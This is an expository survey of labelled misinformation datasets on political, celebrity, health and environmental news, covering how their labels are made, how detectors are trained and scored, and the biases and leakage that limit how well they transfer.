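# Misinformation Datasets for Health, Celebrity, Environmental and Political News, and How Well Detectors Trained on Them Transfer

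## What a labelled misinformation dataset is and how a detector learns from it

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person who spreads it means to deceive. Professional fact-checkers can investigate only a small part of what circulates online, so computer scientists have built programs, called detectors, that rate a text as "real" or "fake", or on a finer scale with ratings such as "mostly true". Most detectors learn from examples. People collect texts and label each one according to how true they judge it to be, and a training procedure adjusts the detector until its ratings agree with the labels. The labelled texts are called a corpus or dataset.

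Researchers often reserve the word "disinformation" for deliberate falsehood, but datasets seldom label lies and honest mistakes differently. In *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification*, a survey of 118 datasets, Murayama (2021) pointed out that many papers define fake news by the intent to deceive but take their labels from fact-checking sites, most of which do not judge intent.

### From a claim to a verdict

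In an invented example, a user posts "Gargling warm salt water every morning prevents influenza" on a social network. A journalist at a fact-checking organisation asks physicians about the claim, finds no trial that supports it, and publishes an article rating it "false". Many organisations tag such articles with ClaimReview, a standard format that search engines can read. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a study built on 236,954 ClaimReview records, reports that each contains the text of the claim, the web address of its source, the rating, the fact-checker's name and organisation, and the date of the check.

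To build a dataset, a researcher downloads thousands of such records and converts the ratings to a common scale. This takes some judgement because the organisations grade differently. PolitiFact, which checks American politicians, has six grades from "true" to "pants on fire", while GossipCop, which checked celebrity stories, scored them from 0 to 10. The salt-water claim becomes one row in a table, with the text in one column and "fake" in the other.

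The researcher then splits the table into a training set and a smaller test set. The detector learns from the training set, and the researcher keeps the test set aside until training is over. *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025), for instance, divided a corpus of short COVID-19 texts into 8,160 training items and 2,041 test items. Some researchers also set aside a third portion, the development set, for choosing settings. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) used 80% of each corpus for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing.

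In training, the detector takes in the salt-water claim and outputs a probability that it is fake, say 0.3. Since the label is "fake", the training procedure computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave the correct label, which here is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. It then slightly adjusts the detector's internal numbers to make the error smaller. After several passes through the training set, the same claim might get 0.9, for an error of about 0.11. Later the detector is run on a post that nobody has checked: "Rinsing your nose with salt water cures the flu." It outputs 0.8, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so it labels the post "fake".

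This detector labels a new text by how closely its wording resembles that of the training texts with each label, without looking anything up. Murayama distinguishes this task, fake news detection, from fact verification, in which the program also receives evidence, such as a Wikipedia passage or a research paper, and uses it to decide whether the claim is correct. Fact verification datasets therefore tend to have labels such as "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information" rather than "real" and "fake".

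The salt-water claim would belong in a claim dataset, whose items are statements of one or two sentences, including tweets. An article dataset holds longer texts, mostly whole news articles. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) sets the boundary at two sentences and calls the longer kind "paragraph datasets". A claim may be too short to check. The guide gives the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can rate without knowing which senator. An article supplies the context, but its single label covers a mix of opinion, background and several separate assertions, some true and some false.

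### Where the labels come from

Six labelling methods account for most of the corpora on politics, celebrities, health and the environment.

- A fact-checker's verdict. The corpus takes over the rating that a professional organisation has published, as LIAR does with about 12,800 short political statements from PolitiFact.
- Source-level labels. Every article gets the label of its publisher, and nobody checks the article itself. In the ISOT corpus the true articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from websites that PolitiFact had identified as unreliable.
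- Expert scoring. Specialists in the subject rate the items themselves. HealthFC, as *OpenFC* (2026) describes it, has 750 health claims with verdicts from medical experts, who drew on systematic reviews and clinical trials.
- Matching to evidence. Annotators compare a claim with passages from a reference source and record whether each passage supports or refutes it. Climate-FEVER pairs 1,535 claims about the climate with five Wikipedia sentences apiece, for 7,675 pairs.
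- Fakes written to order. For FakeNewsAMT, a set of 480 articles, the real news came from reputable websites, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform made up the fake news. The label is certain because the researchers commissioned the falsehood. A program can do the writing too, as it did for the 2,790 false claims in COVID-Fact.
- Copying a claim's label to posts about it. The builders of TruthSeeker2023 took 1,400 claims from PolitiFact, searched Twitter for their keywords, had crowd workers check the tweets that turned up, and so turned 1,400 verdicts into labels for 180,000 tweets.

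Cost strongly influences how a corpus is labelled. Fact-checkers and specialists are careful but slow, and they choose what to check, so a corpus built on their verdicts contains only what they selected. Labelling by publisher costs almost nothing per article. FakeNewsCorpus, for example, labels 9.4 million articles using a list of 1,001 websites. Thibault and colleagues observe that article datasets rely more on crowds and publishers, and claim datasets more on experts, because few projects can pay experts to read that much text.

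### Three kinds of detector

The oldest and simplest kind is the word-count classifier. It reduces a text to a list of how often each word occurs and learns one weight per word. In logistic regression, a common version, the score of a text is

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is the count of word i, wᵢ is its learned weight and b is a constant. The probability that the text is fake is then 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose that "prevents" has a weight of 1.5, "morning" has −0.1, and everything else in the salt-water claim has zero. The score is 1.4 and the probability is 0.80. Anyone can read off the weights and see which words drove the verdict. On the other hand the method discards word order, so "salt water prevents influenza" and "influenza prevents salt water" look the same to it. Thibault and colleagues built a deliberately crude classifier of this family, a random forest (a large set of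 decision trees that vote) with only the 40 most frequent words of each corpus as input. They wanted to test the corpora, and the question was how well a program could do with almost nothing to go on.

Fine-tuned language models start from a network that has already learned a good deal about language. Google released BERT in 2018 after training it to fill in words hidden from ordinary text. Microsoft's DeBERTa, from 2020, refines BERT's design by representing a word's content separately from its position. To turn either model into a detector, a researcher adds a small output layer with one output per label and continues the training on a labelled corpus, a step called fine-tuning. The model processes each word in the context of the words around it, so "prevents" and "does not prevent" can lead to different verdicts. BERT is old for the field but still in use. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence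 Trap* (2026) compares a new method with several detectors, including a fine-tuned BERT.

A prompted large language model needs no training on the corpus. The researcher gives a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 the claim and an instruction to judge it, with either no examples (zero-shot) or a few labelled ones (few-shot) in the prompt. The model can draw on facts from its original training, and some set-ups let it search the web before it answers. Thibault and colleagues ran GPT-4 both with and without search. They warned that much of the test material may already have been in the model's training data. High scores on old claims could then partly reflect memory of the published fact-checks.

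### Scoring a detector

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose we compare a trained detector with a program that always answers "real", using a test set of 100 items, 20 of which are fake.

| | Fakes caught (of 20) | Real items flagged (of 80) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro F1 |
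|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 12 | 4 | 88% | 75% | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| Always "real" | 0 | 0 | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are fake, here 12 of 16. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector catches, here 12 of 20. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. The F1 column in the table is for the label "fake". Macro F1 is the average of that score and the F1 score for "real". The useless program trails the detector by only eight points on accuracy, but by 36 on macro F1.

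Real corpora can be more lopsided than this. Thibault and colleagues report that 93% of the items in CoAID, a COVID-19 corpus, are true and 94% of those in FakeCovid are false. A program that gave every item the corpus's more common label would be over 90% accurate on either one.

The choice of test items matters as much as the choice of measure. An in-domain test uses held-out items from the corpus that supplied the training set, which for the salt-water detector would be other health claims from the same fact-checkers. A cross-domain test uses items from a different corpus or subject, such as magazine stories about film stars. The training data is called the source domain and the new material the target domain. Any difference between them, in subject, length, date or labelling rule, is a domain shift. Most published studies use only one dataset, according to *Fake News Detection: It's All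 in the Data!* (2026), and their scores may overstate how reliable the detectors would be in practice.

Papers on misinformation detection use "domain" in different ways. *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) treats each dataset as its own domain, whatever its subject, so a move from one political corpus to another counts as cross-domain. In *RAAR* (2026), a paper on a retrieval-based detector, "celebrity" is one of several domains within a single combined corpus. In work on source-level labels, a domain is often a website. A "cross-domain" result can therefore involve a change of subject, a change of dataset, or both. The benchmark *misinfo-general* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by naming six ways in which new material can differ from old: time, event, topic, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation.

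### Which subjects the datasets cover

Testing a detector across subjects requires labelled data on each one, and some subjects have more of it than others. Thibault and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2016 to 2024, followed up the references, and found 75 public datasets. They analysed 36 claim datasets and 9 article datasets in depth, and left out the other 30 because these mixed claims and articles with no way to separate them.

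| Main subject | Claim datasets | Article datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Health, vaccination and COVID-19 | 16 | 0 |
| Politics | 3 | 8 |
| Environment | 1 | 0 |
| Celebrities and pop culture | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed or other | 16 | 0 |

Fifteen of the 16 health datasets are about COVID-19. Thibault and colleagues' table lists it as the topic of 14, and the fifteenth, AntiVax, consists of tweets about the COVID-19 vaccines. Only PubHealthTab covers public health in general. The count of eight political article datasets is generous, since the same table lists only three as dealing with politics or an election, four as "various" and one as about the Syrian war. The count of health article datasets is zero partly because it excludes mixed collections such as FakeHealth and ReCOVery, which contain both health news articles and social media posts.

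The proportions are similar in a later survey, *An In-Depth Survey on Multimodal Automatic Fact-Checking Datasets* (Gallegos Carvajal, Portelli and colleagues, 2026), which examined 39 datasets that combine text with images or video. Of these, 59% were not restricted to any topic, 28% covered politics, 15% covered COVID-19 and 13% covered other health misinformation. Some of these categories overlap because a mixed dataset can count under more than one. Climate and the environment appear only in datasets that also cover other topics. The survey omits text-only datasets, so it is not a direct update of the earlier count.

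Newer text corpora add some material on the environment. ClimateCheck, one of the four corpora in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, has 3,199 items built on climate claims from social media. MultiDis, which *ExTax* (2026) uses to test a disinformation detector, has nearly 2,000 English news articles on subjects that include climate change, health and politics. Newer corpora add less on celebrity news. FakeNewsNet is the only dataset for which Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues list entertainment as a topic, and it dates from 2020 and was already among Thibault and colleagues' 75.

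## Political news: rated statements and articles labelled by publisher

Political datasets depend heavily on one organisation, PolitiFact. LIAR and its two successors, LIAR-PLUS and LIAR-New, use PolitiFact's ratings as labels. TruthSeeker2023 applies those ratings to tweets, and ISOT, an article dataset, uses PolitiFact to identify unreliable websites. The meaning of "fake" in these datasets therefore depends on how PolitiFact chooses and grades statements.

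### How PolitiFact chooses and rates a statement

A Florida newspaper, the St. Petersburg Times (now the Tampa Bay Times), started PolitiFact as an election-year project in 2007. The Poynter Institute, a non-profit school of journalism, took over ownership in 2018. Every day, PolitiFact's staff look through speeches, advertisements, interview transcripts and social media posts for statements to check. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists five questions they use to choose among them: whether the statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it might leave a misleading impression, whether it is significant rather than a slip of the tongue, whether people are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. The last question excludes most obviously true statements, because few people wonder about them.

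A reporter then researches the statement and proposes one of six ratings.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly false | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
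| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

Editors make the final decision. According to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, a later version of the rules, three editors discuss with the reporter whether the statement is literally true, whether it is open to another reading, whether the speaker offered proof, and how PolitiFact rated similar statements in the past. The editors then vote, and two votes are enough. A dataset that copies the rating records only the outcome, not whether the vote was split or unanimous.

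The speaker also bears the burden of proof, so a claim can get a low rating for lack of evidence even if nobody has shown it to be wrong. The editors judge a statement by what people knew when it was made, so its rating may not match what people learned later.

### LIAR

Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, built the LIAR dataset from these ratings by downloading 12,836 statements from PolitiFact. Earlier collections of fact-checked claims had 221 and 300 items, too few to train a detector on. LIAR's statements average about 18 words, and most date from 2007 to 2016. They come from news releases, interviews, campaign speeches, television advertisements, debates and social media, and the most common subjects include the economy, health care and taxes. Republicans account for 5,687 statements and Democrats for 4,150. Another 2,185, such as anonymous Facebook posts, have no party affiliation.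 Each rating has between 2,063 and 2,638 statements, except "pants on fire", which has 1,050.

Each row also gives the speaker's job, home state and party, along with a "credit history" that counts the speaker's past ratings in every grade except "true". Mitt Romney's history, for instance, has 19 statements rated "pants on fire" and 58 rated "half true". The counts include the statement in the row itself, so they partly reveal the rating a detector is supposed to predict. Wang told users to subtract the current statement first. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) left out all the information about speakers, partly because a new social media account has no history to look up.

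Some of LIAR's labels rate a politician's consistency on an issue rather than the truth of a statement. They come from PolitiFact's "Flip-O-Meter", whose grades are "no flip", "half flip" and "full flop". Adair stressed that these grades are not a judgement on the politician, since voters often like people who can compromise. Wang treated them as duplicates of "true", "half true" and "false" and merged them. A senator who changed position on a bill may therefore appear in LIAR as the author of a false statement.

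This merger probably explains some of the odder entries. When Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate LIAR's test statements, it gave no usable score for 69 of 1,267. One of the researchers read all 69 and concluded that nobody could rate them without more information. Many are headings that make no claim, such as "On redistricting" and "On banning earmarks". These would make sense on a Flip-O-Meter page, where the heading names the issue on which a politician may have changed position.

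### LIAR-PLUS and the trouble with "half true"

LIAR includes each statement and its verdict but not the reasoning behind the verdict. In *Where is your Evidence*, Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018) introduced LIAR-PLUS, which pairs each LIAR statement with a short justification taken from PolitiFact's article. Most of the articles end with a summary under a heading such as "Our ruling". The researchers' program copied that summary, or the last five sentences if there was none, and deleted the sentence that gave the verdict.

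Adding the justifications raised the F1 score of a word-count classifier on the six ratings from 0.25 to 0.37, but some of them reveal the rating. For example, one statement in the corpus is that Donald Trump had donated more to Democratic candidates than to Republican ones. The program that removed the rating's name from the justification left in a sentence saying that the statement "contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts", which is almost word for word PolitiFact's definition of "mostly false". Alhindi and colleagues attribute the classifier's success on this item to the contrast between the two parties and to words like "but" and "however", but it could equally have learned the stock phrase. New claims also have no justification, because no fact-checker has written about them yet, so scores that depend on the justifications are weak evidence of how well a detector would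 do on unchecked claims.

LIAR-PLUS makes it easier to see what a rating meant. For example, the Florida Democratic Party accused Governor Rick Scott in a television advertisement of taking money from schools to fund further tax breaks for "big, powerful, well-connected corporations". PolitiFact rated the claim "half true" because it found that some large companies had benefited, but so had many other kinds of business, and it was unclear whether the education cuts had paid for the tax cuts.

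Many researchers reduce the six ratings to two, usually by cutting the scale in the middle, as Alhindi and colleagues and Pelrine and colleagues did. "Half true" falls on the upper side, so the advertisement is labelled "real", the same as a statement with nothing wrong with it. The detector then learns to label as real a claim that PolitiFact found exaggerated and perhaps wrong about cause and effect. If the editors had rated it one grade lower, it would have been labelled "fake". The boundary separates a statement that "leaves out important details" from one that "ignores critical facts", and two careful editors could easily disagree about which description fits.

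Thibault and colleagues instead put partly true claims in a separate "mixed" category, which is left out when a test uses only true and false items. The choice makes a large difference because "half true" is the most common rating in LIAR. The three options give the following results for the 10,240 training statements, based on Pelrine and colleagues' counts.

| Treatment of "half true" | Fake | Real | Share fake |
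|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as real | 4,488 | 5,752 | 44% |
| Counted as fake | 6,602 | 3,638 | 64% |
| Left out | 4,488 | 3,638 | 55% |

The first row agrees with *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019), which reports 56% true and 44% fake after the usual split. In the other two rows, most of LIAR is fake. Two papers reporting accuracy on "binary LIAR" may therefore have used different labels, and Pelrine and colleagues excluded several earlier results from their comparison for that reason. They also found that training on the finer scale can improve a detector's accuracy even when it only has to choose between two labels. RoBERTa-large, a variant of BERT, was 64.7% accurate when fine-tuned on six ratings and 63.5% when fine-tuned on two.

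### LIAR-New and statements that nobody can check

Pelrine and colleagues built LIAR-New from 1,957 PolitiFact checks published between the end of September 2021 and mid-November 2022. They wanted statements newer than most of GPT-4's training data, so that the model could not reproduce verdicts from that data. Two of the researchers, both native French speakers, translated every statement into French by hand.

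LIAR-New's ratings are much less even than LIAR's. "False" and "pants on fire" make up 73% of LIAR-New, against 28% of LIAR's training set, and only 48 statements in LIAR-New are "true". When the ratings are grouped into two classes in the usual way, a program that always answered "fake" would be 85% accurate on LIAR-New and 44% accurate on LIAR's training set. This may be because PolitiFact has changed what it checks. Under its partnerships with Facebook and TikTok, the platforms send it posts they already suspect are inaccurate. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the imbalance might suit a system whose users mostly ask about suspicious claims.

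LIAR-New's main addition is a second label that records whether the text gives enough information to judge it. "Possible" means the claim is clear or any missing context matters little. "Hard" means important context is missing but a reader might work it out, as in "Senator X is against the $15 million cut", where a search might reveal which cut the speaker meant. "Impossible" means no search could supply the missing context, or the text makes no claim.

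The labels were difficult to apply. In a first attempt with only "possible" and "impossible" as options, two annotators disagreed on 72 of the 200 statements they both labelled. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then added the "hard" category and a third annotator, and all three labelled the whole set. There were still 342 statements with at least one vote for "possible" and one for "impossible", so the annotators reviewed these again and discussed the ones that stayed in dispute. The final set has 927 possible, 581 hard and 449 impossible statements, which means the annotators judged that nearly a quarter of the truth ratings could not be derived from the text.

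PolitiFact's reporters could rate the 449 impossible statements because they knew who had spoken, when and in answer to what. Most of that context is lost when a dataset keeps only the sentence, and the loss affects what a test measures. GPT-4 did worse on the impossible statements than on the possible ones, as one would expect of a program that judges content, but RoBERTa, trained on the original LIAR, did better on the impossible ones. Pelrine and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned patterns in how PolitiFact's statements are worded and distributed, which would be of no use on other data.

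Other datasets share LIAR-New's problem. Thibault and colleagues had eight experts judge samples from 29 claim datasets. The standard was lenient, requiring that at least three quarters of the items be checkable with the help of a web search. LIAR, LIAR-New and TruthSeeker2023 did not meet it.

### TruthSeeker: one verdict for many tweets

TruthSeeker2023 contains about 180,000 tweets labelled using 1,400 PolitiFact verdicts, or almost 130 tweets per verdict. According to the University of New Brunswick's *The TruthSeeker Dataset*, half of the 1,400 statements were true and half false, and the researchers chose the search keywords by hand. Crowd workers judged how closely each tweet agreed with the original statement, and the majority answer determined the tweet's label, so a tweet that most workers thought endorsed a false statement was labelled false.

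The workers therefore judged only whether a tweet agreed with a claim, while PolitiFact decided the truth of the claim. This division is reasonable because an untrained person can tell whether a tweet repeats a claim far more easily than whether the claim is correct. However, an error in one PolitiFact rating, or a badly chosen keyword, affects many tweets at once.

The repetition also makes the usual random split into training and test sets unreliable. If tweets about the same claim appear in both sets, a detector can score well by recognising the claim. A fairer test would keep all the tweets about one claim in the same set. Names can also reveal the label. Thibault and colleagues found that nearly all the tweets mentioning politicians are labelled "false".

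### Article datasets: BuzzFeed, Horne and Adali, and ISOT

Whole articles are harder to label than statements, and the political article datasets handle this in different ways. The smallest began with reporters at BuzzFeed News, who compiled lists of political stories that spread widely on Facebook during the 2016 US election, some from established newspapers and some from hoax sites. Researchers use a version with 48 fake and 53 real articles. Benjamin Horne and Sibel Adali combined it with 75 real, 75 fake and 75 satirical political articles, which they chose by the publisher's reputation.

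Satire is hard to classify when the only labels are real and fake. Dell'Oglio and colleagues counted it as real, which gave them 123 fake and 203 real articles, but also means that an invented story counts as real if its publisher meant it as a joke. Their overall conclusions stayed the same when they repeated one of their analyses without the datasets that contain satire.

ISOT, from a research group at the University of Victoria in Canada, is more than a hundred times larger. Cultural Cartography's *corpus_isot_fake_news*, the documentation for a lightly cleaned copy, lists 21,416 real articles, all from Reuters, and 22,828 fake ones from various unreliable websites. In *Fake News Dataset*, a re-upload whose description matches ISOT, Rajput (2024) writes that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged those websites as unreliable. On this account, ISOT's labels are source-level.

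Later descriptions of ISOT's labelling are less clear. Dell'Oglio and colleagues list the method as "manual annotation", which suggests that somebody read and judged each article. Cultural Cartography's page can be misread in the same way, since it also gives PolitiFact and Wikipedia as the basis for deciding "veracity". ISOT's size makes article-by-article checking very unlikely. LIAR, which covers almost ten years of PolitiFact's work, has fewer than 13,000 short statements, while ISOT has over 44,000 articles, mostly from two years.

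Publisher labels mark an inaccurate Reuters report as "real" and an accurate report on an unreliable website as "fake". A detector can also learn to recognise Reuters articles, which often begin with a place name followed by "(Reuters)", because this is easier than judging truth. The PolitiFact half of FakeNewsNet avoids this problem because its labels come from checks of individual stories.

The same articles also appear under other names. *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data* describes a corpus of 72,134 articles, 35,028 real and 37,106 fake, compiled from four older collections, two of which are called "Reuters" and "BuzzFeed Political". The sizes are consistent with "Reuters" being ISOT and "BuzzFeed Political" being the set of 101 election stories. If so, ISOT supplies about 60% of WELFake, and a detector trained on WELFake and tested on ISOT would be tested on articles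 from its own training data.

### Would other fact-checkers agree?

Every PolitiFact-based label is one organisation's verdict, so the datasets cannot show whether another fact-checker would have reached the same one. Wang made a partial check by reading a random sample of PolitiFact's reports and recording whether he agreed with their conclusions. The kappa was 0.82, much higher than the 0.31 for LIAR-New's first round of checkability labels. But Wang could see the journalists' reasoning and sources, so his agreement shows that the reports are convincing. It does not show that someone given only the statement would choose the same rating out of six.

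### The charge of selection bias

Critics of PolitiFact have focused on how it chooses statements. In Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota blog, Eric Ostermeier analysed 511 ratings from January 2010 to January 2011. PolitiFact had checked about as many statements by current and former Republican officeholders (191) as by Democratic ones (179), but it rated 39% of the Republican statements "false" or "pants on fire", against 12% of the Democratic ones. Ostermeier accepted that Republicans might have said more false things, but he complained that PolitiFact did not explain its selection well enough for anyone to tell. Adair, then its editor, had said on television in 2009 that the staff checked things they were "curious about", especially if they thought the speaker was wrong.

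PolitiFact responds that it does not try to balance the parties. Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, wrote that its journalists pay no attention to who got the last bad rating, and that people who make more inaccurate statements get more checks. PolitiFact later added to its rules that it checks the party in power more often. In 2025, a Creators opinion column, *When 'Fact-Checkers' Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*, counted 68 checks of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of the year. Republicans then held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so PolitiFact's rule predicts more checks of Republicans, but not how many more.

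Counts like these cannot separate biased selection from a real difference between the parties. That would require rating a random sample of everything politicians said, and PolitiFact does not choose statements at random or claim to. In either case, the speaker's party predicts the label, which is a problem for anyone training a detector. If "half true" counts as real, 53% of the Republican statements in Ostermeier's table are fake, compared with 25% of the Democratic ones. A program that called every Republican statement fake and every Democratic one real would be right 64% of the time, without using the content of any statement. Always answering "real" would be right 61% of the time, so the advantage is small. A text-only detector can gain some of this advantage too, from the names and slogans that each party uses.

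### Mostly American politics

Nearly all of this material is about the United States. The speakers in LIAR are mainly American politicians, although PolitiFact had an Australian partner site in 2013, and the French half of LIAR-New is translated American claims. CT-FAN-22, which Pelrine and colleagues also used, draws on 20 fact-checking websites and includes 586 German articles for testing only. The clearest exception among the article datasets is FA-KES, which is about the war in Syria.

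The datasets also cover few elections. The BuzzFeed, Horne and ISOT articles cluster around the 2016 presidential race, and LIAR's statements end at about the same time. LIAR-New extends just past the November 2022 midterms. The older sets include thousands of claims about Barack Obama's health care law for a detector to train on, but none about the COVID-19 vaccines.

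## Celebrity news: a small set of paired articles and the GossipCop archive

The two main celebrity datasets depend on GossipCop, just as the political datasets depend on PolitiFact. GossipCop was a website that scored entertainment stories from 0 (false) to 10 (true) until it closed in 2021. One of the datasets, Celebrity, is a small set of paired magazine articles. The other, the entertainment half of FakeNewsNet, has about 22,000 articles and more than a million tweets about them. Celeb-DF has a similar name but is a collection of face-swapped videos for testing whether a program can recognise altered footage.

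### Celebrity: fake stories paired with genuine ones

*Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced both the Celebrity and FakeNewsAMT datasets. Many earlier projects had used satire as their fake news, so a detector trained on it might learn to recognise humour. Others had used fact-checking sites, most of which dealt with politics.

For the Celebrity dataset, the team collected stories about actors, singers, socialites and politicians from tabloids and magazines such as Entertainment Weekly, People and RadarOnline. They checked the claims against gossip-checking sites, including GossipCop, and other reports, then paired each fake article with a genuine one.

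In several of the first pairs, the genuine article was a denial of the fake one. For example, "Aniston gets into fight with husband" was paired with "Aniston did NOT get into fight with husband". A detector could have picked out the genuine article in such pairs by looking for the word "not", so the team replaced the denial with "Aniston and Husband enjoy dinner", an article from the day of the alleged fight. They also drew on more publications to get a wider range of people and topics, because celebrity magazines keep covering the same few stars and their divorces, pregnancies and fights.

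These replacements made the wording more varied but weakened the connection within each pair, since a couple can have dinner and a fight on the same day. In another pair, the genuine article reports that Kanye West posted a family photograph amid rumours of a divorce. The fake one alleges that Kim Kardashian was having an affair but also quotes her representatives, who called the story "fabricated", so the label "fake" covers their denial as well as the allegation.

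The 2017 preprint of *Automatic Detection of Fake News* describes 100 fake and 100 genuine articles, while the released dataset has 250 of each. The best accuracy on either corpus is 78% in the preprint and 76% in the conference version (Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018). The figures below are from the preprint, so they may not hold exactly for the released data.

### FakeNewsAMT: fakes written by crowd workers

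To build FakeNewsAMT, the researchers first took 40 real news stories on each of six subjects (sports, business, entertainment, politics, technology and education) from outlets such as CNN, the New York Times and Bloomberg, and checked them against several sources. They kept only a short excerpt of each, often the first two or three paragraphs, because rewriting a full article would have been too much work for a crowd worker.

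Each of the 240 excerpts then went to a different worker in the United States, who wrote a fake version. The team asked the workers to write a new headline and a text of about the same length, in a journalistic style, with the same names and nothing unrealistic. One excerpt reported that Nintendo's Switch games console would cost $299. The fake version lowered the price to $99 and described it as a two-month promotion limited to 250,000 consoles. The team collected all 240 fakes in about five days and checked each one by hand.

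The real and fake texts in FakeNewsAMT match closely in subject and length, but journalists wrote the real ones and crowd workers wrote the fakes. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues thought the workers had imitated news style well. Even so, their most accurate classifier for this corpus, at 78%, used only measures of readability, such as the number of long words. On Celebrity, where both kinds of article came from publications, a classifier using the same measures was 50% accurate, no better than chance. The FakeNewsAMT classifier may have partly learned to tell journalists from crowd workers, which would help explain why detectors trained on one of these corpora do poorly on the other.

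### How well people did

Two volunteers read every article in both corpora, in random order, and labelled each one "fake" or "legitimate". They had come across fewer than 5% of the stories before.

| | Celebrity | FakeNewsAMT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles (fake + real) | 100 + 100 | 240 + 240 |
| Average words, fake | 399 | 132 |
| Average words, real | 709 | 139 |
| Accuracy of the two readers | 80% and 77% | 71% and 70% |
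| Agreement between them | 73% (kappa 0.45) | 70% (kappa 0.38) |
| Accuracy of a classifier using all features | 73% | 74% |

The two readers beat the classifier on celebrity news but not on the other corpus. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues concluded that people are better at recognising fake celebrity stories than other fake news. However, the two corpora differ in more than subject. The celebrity articles are three to five times as long, which gave the readers more text to judge from, and the fake ones came from real publications instead of crowd workers. Two readers are also too few to say much about people in general.

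Together, the agreement figures and accuracies imply that both readers were wrong about roughly one in twelve of the celebrity articles and one in seven of the FakeNewsAMT texts. The readers would have shared fewer mistakes if their errors had been independent, so some articles were probably misleading to readers in general.

### MisSpans: marking the false parts of a story

*MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) marks which parts of 280 fake stories are false, a detail that a label for a whole article does not provide. The stories are all 240 from FakeNewsAMT and 40 from Celebrity. In their 1,749 sentences, two annotators marked the shortest stretch of words that conveyed each piece of misinformation. They also recorded whether it contradicted the genuine story or added something the genuine story did not mention, and wrote a short explanation.

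One sentence can contain several such stretches. A genuine education story reported that nearly 40% of the American institutions that answered a survey had seen a drop in international applications. The fake version claimed that almost 70% of US colleges and universities had seen an increase of at least 1% over two years. The annotators marked six stretches in that sentence, including "70", "increase" and the misspelling "recieved".

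The annotators decided what was false using only the paired genuine story, not their outside knowledge. This works fairly well for FakeNewsAMT, where the fake is an altered copy of the genuine text, but less well for Celebrity, where the two articles may describe different events. A true detail that appears only in the fake article counts as misinformation, so the denial by Kardashian's representatives could be marked false because the genuine article does not mention it.

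Liu and colleagues gave 15 language models the same task, with both stories in the prompt. The best F1 score without an example in the prompt was 0.30 under strict matching, which penalises a model for starting or ending a stretch of text in the wrong place, and 0.43 when any overlap counted. The two annotators scored 0.70 and 0.85 against each other on a sample of 30 stories, after resolving one common type of disagreement. The models often marked a whole phrase when one word was wrong, or found one error in a sentence and missed the others.

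These results do not show whether celebrity stories are easier or harder than the rest. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 has an overall strict score of 0.302, yet it scores 0.308 or higher on each of the seven subjects. An overall F1 score cannot be lower than the score on every subject, so the scores by subject must have come from a different calculation or a different set of stories.

### FakeNewsNet: two halves with different labelling rules

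FakeNewsNet (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) is much larger than Celebrity. It has a political half, based on PolitiFact, and an entertainment half, based on GossipCop. Both halves include news articles and the Twitter activity around them.

| | PolitiFact, fake | PolitiFact, real | GossipCop, fake | GossipCop, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 432 | 624 | 5,323 | 16,817 |
| Articles with text | 420 | 528 | 4,947 | 16,694 |
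| Articles with images | 336 | 447 | 1,650 | 16,767 |
| Tweets posting the news | 164,892 | 399,237 | 519,581 | 876,967 |

Other papers give different counts, partly because researchers have to download the material themselves and some of it has disappeared. *Credulous Users and Fake News* (2020) reports recovering 5,135 of the fake GossipCop items and 15,759 of the real ones. *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (2021) also reports smaller numbers and notes that fake items had vanished more often than real ones. Even Shu and colleagues give two different counts of fake GossipCop stories, 6,048 in their text and 5,323 in their table.

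In the political half, both the real and fake labels come from PolitiFact's verdicts. The entertainment half needed another source of real stories because GossipCop mostly published debunkings, and almost 90% of its stories had scores below 5. Shu and colleagues labelled the stories with scores below 5 as fake. They labelled everything published by E! Online, an entertainment news site they considered trustworthy, as real.

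The GossipCop half therefore mixes two kinds of label. A fact-checker examined each fake story, but the real stories have only source-level labels, which have the same weaknesses as the labels in ISOT. *Words are the Window to the Soul* (2020) attributes the GossipCop labels to the creators of FakeNewsNet, which is correct for the real stories.

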